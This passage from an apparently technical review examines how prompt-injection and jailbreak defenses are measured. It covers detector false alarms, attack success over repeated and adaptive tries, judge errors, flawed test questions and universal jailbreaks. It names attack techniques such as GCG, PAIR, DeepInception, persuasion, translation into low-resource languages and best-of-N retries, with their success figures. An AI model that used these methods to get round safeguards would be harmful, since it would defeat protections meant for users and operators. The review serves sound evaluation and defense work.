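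Even a fairly accurate detector can do this much damage, because an agent may read many tool results in one task. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless results, independently of each other, and one false alarm is enough to ruin a task. A task that needs ten results then has a 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, chance of avoiding a false alarm, so the detector ruins about 40% of such tasks.

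Training can also break an agent's ability to complete tasks. Shilov and colleagues report that ASIDE, a defense that changes how the model encodes untrusted text, completed only 10% of tasks on AgentDojo and close to none on three other agent benchmarks, because the model did not produce usable tool calls. A low attack success rate for that agent would be hard to interpret.

Measured benign utility also depends on which cases are tested. SecAlign trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Shilov and colleagues tested the Llama-3.3-70B version on school mathematics problems without any attack. It solved 92.2% when the prompt contained only the problem, about as many as the original model. When the prompt also included one worked example, it solved 2.0%, while the original model solved 93.7%. A test without worked examples would have missed this loss. A gap of that size is hard to dismiss,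 although Shilov and colleagues had a reason to look for such failures because they were comparing SecAlign with their own defense.

Easy tasks can hide a loss of utility in the same way. On WASP's GitLab cases, Baya and the agent that masks untrusted content both completed all of the user tasks. When Chow and colleagues tried both on 154 more varied GitLab tasks, the masking agent completed 75.3% and Baya completed 92.9%. An agent like Baya, which must write its plan before reading anything, cannot carry out a request like "find my boss's email and do whatever it says". According to an earlier analysis that Chow and colleagues cite, the benchmark they used to measure utility contains no such tasks, so this limitation never lowers Baya's score.

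### False alarms when attacks are rare

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than real traffic does, which makes filters look more precise than they will be in use. Suppose a filter checks a million exchanges and flags 0.05% of them, or 500. If ten of the million are truly harmful and the filter catches all ten, then 490 flags are false alarms and only 2% of the flags are right:

$$\frac{10}{10 + 490} = 2\%$$

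On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, the same filter catches all 1,000 harmful ones and, at the same false-alarm rate, wrongly flags an average of about 0.5 harmless ones. More than 99.9% of its flags are therefore correct. Only the share of harmful exchanges differs from the previous case.

Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the filter only declines to answer, it inconveniences 490 people in a million, and few operators would object. If each flag suspends an account, 49 of every 50 suspended accounts belong to innocent users. Human reviewers who find only one real case in 50 may also stop reading carefully. Anthropic describes the downside of its classifiers as the share of traffic they block. That figure puts an upper limit on the total inconvenience but doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

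A small test cannot establish a very low false-alarm rate. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer caught 99.5% of attacks with no false alarms. When a tester sees no false alarms in *n* harmless cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so even if none of them produced a false alarm, the true rate could be about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

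## How many tries the attacker gets

An attacker who fails can usually try again. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models in a public contest that the security company Gray Swan hosted. The contest had 44 scenarios, each with a rule to break. In one, participants had to get a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives enough figures to work out three success rates for the same contest:

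- About 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%.
- The average rate per user session was 12.7%.
- Participants broke every model in every scenario, which makes 100%.

The rate per attempt is the share of attacks that succeed. The rate per goal within K attempts is the probability that an attacker with K tries achieves a particular goal. A campaign rate measures whether an attacker, or a group of them, achieves the goal in any of their attempts. The contest's 100% is a campaign rate, and it took an average of about 1,900 attempts per scenario and model.

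Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a browser test that gives the attacker 100 attempts in each web environment. With the newest safeguards, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 1.4%. This is the share of individual attacks that worked, not the share of environments with at least one successful attack. If the agent encountered all 100 attacks in each environment, the second share could be anything from 1.4% (every success in the same few environments) to 100% (one or two successes in each).

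### The formula for repeated tries

Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and no try affects another. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all K tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>K</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each try succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 50% after 69 tries, 60% after 90 and 98% after 400. A defense that cuts *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance to 9% after 90 tries and 33% after 400, and it takes 693 tries to reach 50%. That is a real improvement against a person typing prompts by hand, but a script can easily make 693 attempts.

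### Why the formula overshoots

Real models do not follow this curve. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its contests. Willison (2025) transcribes the chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The formula column starts from each model's rate at one try.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 10 tries, by the formula | 100 tries |
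|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% |

At 100 tries the formula predicts more than 99% for every model, so for Opus 4.5 it is off by 36 points.

The system card reports these figures as success rates after k attempts but does not define the unit. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which introduced the benchmark, uses the behavior as its unit, meaning one forbidden act in one scenario. A behavior counts as broken if any of the k queries succeeds. The 63.0% therefore most likely means that 63% of behaviors were broken at least once in 100 attempts.

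The formula overshoots because attackers can elicit some behaviors quickly and others hardly ever. Suppose each try had a 7.5% chance of success for 63% of behaviors and no chance for the other 37%. The average success rate would be 4.7% after one try, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly the published figures. The real spread of difficulty is surely less tidy, but the example shows how the formula can be right for each behavior and wrong for the average. Attackers succeed early on the easy behaviors, so later tries matter only for the hard ones. As long as tries at the same behavior are independent, unequal difficulty can only make the average lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 63% as the success rate for an attacker with 100 attempts. That is fair for a scenario picked at random, but an attacker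 who wants one of the easy ones is almost certain to succeed.

An earlier test had a similar result. When CAISI repeated its hijacking attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, just two tries would have given an 82% chance of at least one success.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the average success rate is then approximately

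$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of unbroken goals now shrinks as a power of N, much more slowly than (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. With α = 0.4, for example, ten times as many tries cut the unbroken share by about 60%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces such power laws to the many goals with a tiny chance of success on each try. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline.

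A Beta distribution can't represent a group of goals on which attacks never succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found many behaviors for which all 100 draws failed, along with others for which nearly every draw succeeded, and had to add a separate group with zero chance of success. The Opus 4.5 figures seem to need such a group too, because a Beta distribution that matches the model's attack success rates at one and ten tries predicts about 85% at a hundred, which is higher than the reported rate.

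The curve may also flatten because the testers ran out of attacks. The original benchmark contained 4,700 attacks for 44 behaviors, or about 107 each. If Gray Swan used a similar stock for Opus 4.5, 100 tries would have nearly exhausted it, and the result would show only that 37% of behaviors survived those particular attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that determined attackers with time to iterate would probably do better.

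### Comparing attacks that had different numbers of tries

Chouldechova and colleagues liken a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model, to a flawed drug trial. One attack, generation exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. For each request, its inventors drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the best of the 392, and had a separate judge decide whether that response was harmful. The other attack, GCG, spent 500 steps optimizing a suffix for each request and then got a single response. The published success rates were 89% for generation exploitation and 31% for GCG.

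If each response to a request has only a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 responses will be. The 58-point gap therefore can't show which attack is better. A fairer comparison would have counted GCG's best result too, over 392 of the 500 suffixes it had produced along the way.

Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 responses per request at each randomness setting on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and those small chances added up over 49 tries.

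They also tested how often repetition succeeds without any attack. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The study that had supplied the requests reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also with about 50 tries, and less than 60% for most of the others. The 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, because the two studies used different judges and a judge that sometimes errs has 50 chances per request to count a failure as a success. The 83% also isn't evidence about current models. But the baseline takes little compute, and anyone who credits a new attack with its best of K tries should first check that it beats K plain repeats.

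Even when two attacks get the same number of tries, which one does better can depend on that number. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that the ADV-LLM attack did better than random changes to the prompt's text when each had one try. By 15 tries, the random changes did better.

### Attackers who learn, and how long to let them

An attacker who reads the replies and adjusts can beat the formula. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant whose context includes a previous user's password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, while the defender started afresh each time. These are the shares of battles that the attacker had won by each round, with 315 battles per defender:

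| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Starting from 0.3%, the formula predicts less than 5% after 15 rounds, so here learning raised the success rate more than unequal difficulty lowered it. A separate experiment on three of the scenarios confirms that memory was the reason. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers who could not won none.

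The choice of cutoff can also affect a ranking, as the table shows. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 through round ten and slightly better by round 15. The final difference is well within the noise, but a developer could have published either order. Jain and colleagues chose 15 rounds to limit computation, and the success rate was still rising when they stopped. They reported slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in their conference abstract and revised them in the later full text.

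Unequal difficulty can lower an attacker's success rate over many attempts by more than learning raises it. In Anthropic's coding test, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the rate with 200 attempts would be about 45%.

Fifteen rounds are very few for a defense that has to last for months. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* used an attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions. It sent ten prompts per round and built each round on the best of the previous one. One defense, the "sandwich", puts security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions. It leaked something in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277 rounds. The worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95 on a scale where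 1 is full disclosure.

The sandwich and four other defenses reached a score of at least 0.9, in rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. Scores rose suddenly after long stretches near zero, so low early scores did not show that a defense was safe. The researchers warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can badly overestimate a defense. Even 100 rounds may be too few, because two of these five defenses would still have looked sound at that point. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells such tests and benefits when customers want longer ones, but their data support the warning.

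### What zero successes show

The 3/*n* limit on unseen false alarms applies to unseen attack successes too, and it follows from the formula for repeated tries. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With any higher success rate, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound. For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

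The bound assumes that each try is an independent draw from the attacks of interest. Adaptive attackers violate that assumption because their later tries are better than their earlier ones. In Jain and colleagues' memory experiment, the attackers without memory won 0 of 36 battles, which gives an upper bound of about 8% on their win rate. That bound applied only to attackers who do not learn, and the attackers with memory won 36% of their battles. Similarly, Opus 4.6 lost none of 315 battles in the first round, which gives a bound of about 1%, but it had lost 7.9% of them by round 15.

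Repeated tries at the same goal also inflate *n*. Anthropic's computer-use test found no successful attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario. The other 200-attempt rates in that test (14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%) are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so it probably had 14 scenarios. A tester who treated all 2,800 possible attempts as independent would get an upper bound of 0.1%. But to estimate the share of similar scenarios that such an attacker could break, the tester has an *n* of only 14, which gives an upper bound of about 19%. Anthropic sensibly describes the test as saturated and plans stronger attacks. *Depth, Not Breadth* drew 100 responses for each of 100 behaviors and gives an upper bound of 3.6% where nothing succeeded. That is the bound for 100 independent cases under a slightly stricter convention, so it matches the number of behaviors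 rather than the 10,000 responses.

The largest test with no successful attacks is in the Swept AI study, where a filter that blocks any response containing text from the secret instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The formula would put the leak rate below 0.02%, but those attacks came from three runs of one attacker, each building on its own earlier rounds, so they amount to far fewer than 15,000 independent tries. The better reason to trust the filter is that it matches text by a rule the attacker's prompts can't change. But a secret that the model encodes would get past the filter, a weakness the researchers acknowledge, and also past the study's scoring.

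### Choosing K for a deployment

For a planted web page, the number of tries is the number of agents that read it. Anthropic points out that a single malicious page can compromise any agent that processes it. If an injection works on 0.1% of visits and 10,000 agents visit, the attacker can expect ten victims. This expected number is *p* times the number of visits, whether or not the visits are independent. For an operator who wants to know how many customers will be harmed, the relevant measure is therefore the success rate per attempt, weighted by how often agents meet such pages.

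If one success does all the damage, as when an attacker steals a company's master password, the report should give the success rate within K attempts, and K should be large. Limiting attempts in the live system may not help much, because attackers can often practice on their own account with the same product and use only the version that works. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful battles in fresh sessions, and they worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but only 12% against other models. An attacker who has practiced on the same model as the target may therefore need only one or two live tries.

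A defense that only lowers the chance of success per try can do almost nothing against an attacker who can try many times. In the computer-use test, Anthropic's added safeguards cut the attack success rate for Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1% on a single attempt. With 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. If there were 14 scenarios, that is a difference of one scenario, so the safeguards probably did no harm, but they gave no visible protection at 200 attempts.

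In very large deployments, K is too large to test directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes extrapolating from a smaller test. It estimates how likely each of 1,000 test queries is to produce the bad behavior, and measures how that probability rises from the worst 1% of queries to the worst 0.1%. It then extends the trend to predict the probability for the worst query among 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries, and sampling ordinary queries will not account for new kinds of attack.

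A small K is realistic when failure costs the attacker something. Suppose each failed try gets the attacker's account banned with probability *b*. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of triggering a ban, an attacker with one account has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, the attacker would eventually succeed. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 62% if the accounts' chances are independent. The protection therefore depends as much on how hard it is to open a new account as on how well the operator detects failures. A developer who reports a low number of attempts (K) because of bans should say how many accounts the attacker had.

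A defending model can resist more attacks if it has access to earlier attempts, even when the attacker isn't banned. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model see the previous rounds, the same attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. A chatbot loses this advantage if each new chat starts without a record of the earlier ones.

Account bans work against people who attack through their own accounts, such as someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot. They do little against indirect injection, because the account that encounters the attack belongs to the victim. The operator can block the page or the sender instead, but only after noticing the attack, and by then many agents may have read the malicious content.

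## What counts as a successful attack

A judge has to decide which of an attacker's attempts worked. Judges range from a list of phrases to a panel of people, and two judges can produce very different success rates for the same answers.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches an answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the jailbreak as successful if it finds none. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same result, but an answer can avoid those phrases and still be useless. Some testers reuse filters built to detect toxic content. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that these filters don't measure attack success, because an answer can be toxic without helping the attacker, or polite and still helpful to the attacker.

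A trained classifier is a model that developers have fine-tuned on labeled examples. The best-known one comes from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. It takes a description of the harmful behavior and the tested model's answer, and returns yes or no. Other testers give a general-purpose model written instructions for judging the answer.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted a judge that measures how much an answer would help the attacker. Their judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

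$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer that is completely vague and unconvincing. An answer with ratings of 3 and 4 scores 0.625. The score does not measure whether the information is correct, since a convincing answer can be wrong.

An earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried this, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as less likely to refuse, so they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. A judge that only checks for refusals doesn't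 measure this loss of quality.

Souly and colleagues also had people rate 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, refusal matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than the raters did, and OpenAI's moderation filter scored them 0.16 lower. The average scores from HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT were both within about 0.01 of the raters' average.

Mu later compared six judges on two other sets of human-labeled answers, using the same underlying model for the five that need one. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of answers in the first set and 93.0% in the second. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed most often, on 92.3% and 95.2%. JADES's developers created the first set, but JADES also had the highest agreement on the second.

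For agents, the judge is usually code that inspects the simulated inbox or bank account after the run, as in *AgentDojo* (2024). *AgentArmor* (2025), a defense paper, notes that such a check can be strict. If the goal is to forward all unread emails to the attacker and the agent leaves one out, the attack counts as a failure, even though the attacker received nearly all of them. It also counts as a failure if the agent misspells the attacker's address, though only that typing error kept the attacker from getting the emails.

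Other checks are too loose. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain the 16.3% attack success rate against their Sanitizer on Agent Security Bench this way: the benchmark counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success, though several of those tools do nothing harmful. *Render Before Reading* uses both a loose rule and a strict one. Its test with uploaded documents counts any call to the targeted tool, whatever the details, while its main AgentDojo results count only attacks that achieve the exact goal. Without a defense, GPT-5.4 mini's attack success rate was 75.0% on the first test and 29.2% on the second. The tasks also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the rules.

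### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters for jailbreaks. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 harmful requests from a common test set called AdvBench. They then applied refusal matching, a trained classifier, and a Qwen3-30B model following StrongREJECT's instructions, which counted scores above 0.5 as successes. These are the average success rates over the three models:

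| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (an attacker model refines the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested science fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (optimized suffix) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search for prompts) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
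| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The first two judges rank translation into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic as the best attack, and the third ranks it as the worst. The classifier was given 50 Vicuna answers and counted 40 as successes. Nguyen and colleagues read all 50 and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so at least 21 of the 40 counted successes were just translations.

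No judge is consistently the strictest. The classifier labeled no DeepInception attempts as successful, while the usefulness judge labeled more than a third as successful. Refusal matching usually gives the highest success rates, but it gave lower rates than the usefulness judge for two attacks on Vicuna, presumably because some of the helpful answers contained a phrase from the refusal list.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement between judges does not show which one is wrong. The judges may define success differently, or they may apply the same definition with different errors. Finding the errors requires independent labels for individual answers, which the study did not collect. The study also did not check the usefulness judge against human ratings, and the same Qwen3 model helped write the PAP prompts and guided the PAIR search. The 31 translations are good evidence against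 the first two judges on that attack, but they don't show that the third judge's 52.7% for PAP is right.

The table also compares attacks that were allowed different numbers of tries. On Vicuna, rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception 32% under the usefulness judge, but rewriting could draw up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five answers, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. They also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

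In another experiment, the researchers sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each, at their software's default randomness setting. With a single answer per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. When the best of 100 answers counted, it was 100% under refusal matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the usefulness judge. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated about 42%, though without written criteria. Some answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Repetition therefore seems to elicit real harmful answers from this old model, but for perhaps half as many requests as refusal matching suggests.

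### How a judge's errors change the rate

Let α be the true success rate. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A fraction α of the answers are real successes, and the judge counts TPR of those. The remaining 1 − α are failures, and the judge counts FPR of those. The expected reported rate is therefore

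$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. For 100 answers from each system, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Real successes counted | Failures wrongly counted | Reported rate | Correct verdicts |
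|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% | 38 + 42 = 80 |
| System B | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 45 + 35 = 80 |

One system can look safer than another only because the judge requires more before counting its answers as harmful. The judge's overall accuracy can't reveal this, so testers need to measure how often it misses harmful answers and how often it marks safe ones as harmful, separately for each system and each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. The attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. In the same study, the judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

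False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 2% of failed ones as successes, and a defense cuts the true success rate from 1% to 0.1%. The reported rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.1%, so a tenfold improvement looks like a reduction of about a quarter. After the defense, about 96% of the reported successes are false.

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for α:

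$$\alpha=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This correction is unreliable at low rates. If the tester in the example believed the FPR was 1.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would be 0.7%, nearly seven times the true rate. It is safer to read the reported successes, as Nasr and colleagues did in their study of 12 defenses. There would be only about 21 to read out of 1,000 attempts. Reading them removes the false positives but does not find any successes the judge missed.

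Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a failed try for a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if all 50 tries at each goal failed, a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would still count 39.5% of goals as successes, assuming its errors are independent. The lowest false positive rates Mu measured were 3.9% and 5.8%, both for JADES.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether attacks benefit from such errors in practice. People labeled 6,642 answers that a version of StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a prompt and can try up to 10,000 times per request, had the highest reported success rate. It dropped to last place after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of that attack's judged successes that people had confirmed.

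The paper also reports that four other judges did little better than a coin flip at matching the human labels, and that averaging several judges did not fix the problem. This result probably understates how accurate judges are in ordinary use, because the sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The human labelers also counted partial compliance with caveats as harmful, whether or not the information was correct, so some of the disagreement may again come from different definitions. The finding about Best-of-N is more robust, because the reported rate is based on exactly these flagged answers.

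### Judges that miss real successes

A judge that is too strict about what counts as a successful attack can make a defense look better than it is. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judge models the same instructions and the same 900 answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B to jailbreak prompts. Each judge had to label every answer as a refusal, evasive, compliant or gibberish. Claude Opus 5 labeled 19.9% of the answers as compliant, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that researchers can run on their own computers, labeled none that way.

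The Llama judge labeled none of the 128 answers that the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had labeled compliant as compliant. It called 96 of them evasive and 32 refusals. Its TPR relative to the reference judge was therefore zero, and with a TPR of zero, the reported success rate does not rise when the true rate does. The usual check might not have revealed this problem, because the two judges agreed on 78.0% of the answers. The reference judge had labeled 71.6% of the answers as refusals, so a judge that called everything a refusal would have agreed with it almost as often.

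The instructions described evasive answers as ones that deflect into fiction or general education without giving harmful detail. Many jailbreaks ask for harmful detail inside a story or a historical account, and the small judges seem to have labeled the answers by their style and missed the detail. Human raters also found compliant answers, at a rate of about 28%, though that estimate comes from a sample of only 89. Bin Safi suggests that testers publish how many answers received each label. A reader who saw 720 refusals, 180 evasive answers and no compliant ones would know to check the evasive answers.

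If a judge misses the same share of successful attacks with and without a defense, the relative reduction it reports is still roughly accurate. The comparison becomes unreliable when the defense changes the style of the answers. Suppose the true success rate stays at 20%, but the defended model adds disclaimers to its harmful answers. If the judge recognizes 90% of plain harmful answers and 30% of those with disclaimers, the reported rate falls from 18% to 6% without any gain in safety. Judges can be very sensitive to style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a study in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

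The written rules for labeling answers can matter as much as the judge. Bin Safi had Claude Opus 5 label answers from Qwen2.5-7B, then made three decisions about doubtful cases. For example, some models that were asked how to steal card data explained how to protect it instead, and Bin Safi counted these replies as evasive rather than as refusals. Together, the three decisions raised the share of answers that were not refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share of compliant answers hardly changed, from 21.8% to 22.0%. A paper that counts every non-refusal as a success could therefore report either 42.3% or 58.7% for the same answers.

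### Test questions that are not harmful

Even if a judge identifies compliance perfectly, the attack success rate is misleading when complying does no harm. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues sent repeatedly to Llama 2 came from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and covered 16 categories of use that AI companies forbid, with ten requests in each. In that comparison, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded even without a jailbreak, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% or more did.

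Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that the companies' policies don't forbid under any reasonable reading. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A model that answers these is behaving properly, but the test counts each answer as a successful attack. Such answers probably account for some of the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues measured by repeating these requests.

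Other test sets have similar faults. Souly and colleagues found a request for ideas on using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and questions that no model could answer, such as whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" when the prompt lists none. Harmless questions raise the success rate, while unanswerable ones lower it if the judge requires useful information. For their own set of 313 requests, they checked that leading models refused each one without a jailbreak and that a person with internet access could give a good answer within an hour.

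Removing the question about dating apps is a correction, because the test is meant to measure how often a model gives forbidden help, and answering that question is never forbidden. Removing text-only attacks from a test of an agent is different, because the attacker may still get something they wanted. The claim then has to become narrower, and keeping it broad would be an evasion.

Testers should also base their reason for removing a request on the request itself and the written policy. They should apply that reason to every request, including those the model refused, before they know the results. They should then use the same shortened list for every system they compare, including the undefended one. Rereading only the successful attacks, as in the FIDES review, can only lower the attack success rate.

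The attack success rate can depend heavily on how borderline requests are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. Many began with "Can you", so a model could say it was able to help without doing anything forbidden. In the examples they examined, Llama 3 refused only the clear violation. If every non-refusal counts as a success, the attack success rate is 90% on all ten requests, 88% without the two harmless ones, and 0% if the borderline ones are also excluded. Testers should decide how to treat borderline requests before they see any answers, and report the rate both with and without them.

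## Universal jailbreaks: a narrowed claim under test

A developer can also narrow what counts as a successful attack before testing, by arguing that most jailbreaks that work do little harm. Anthropic argues this about help with weapons, and judges its main defense largely by whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Since 2025 it has published several tests of this narrower claim, in enough detail to check how well the evidence supports it.

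### Why count only universal jailbreaks

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, set out the argument in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They are concerned with someone who has no scientific training and wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They argue that a language model makes a real difference to this person only under three conditions:

- The answers are reliable, because a novice can't check them.
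- The model helps with the vast majority of the questions, because the work has many steps and the novice needs guidance throughout.
- The answers are detailed and specific, because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a procedure.

A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that stopping universal jailbreaks would greatly reduce the risk, even if people can still occasionally extract a forbidden answer.

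Some evidence suggests that getting reliable answers is an obstacle for attackers. In a follow-up study, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) took two jailbreaks that got past an earlier version of the defense and applied them to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak, 49% with one of them and 32.3% with the other. A novice could not tell which answers were wrong.

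Sharma and colleagues quantify the condition about many steps by modeling a weapons project as a chain of steps. They assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. In the simplest case, where the steps are independent and a partial answer is useless, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. They describe their own model as an illustration, not an estimate.

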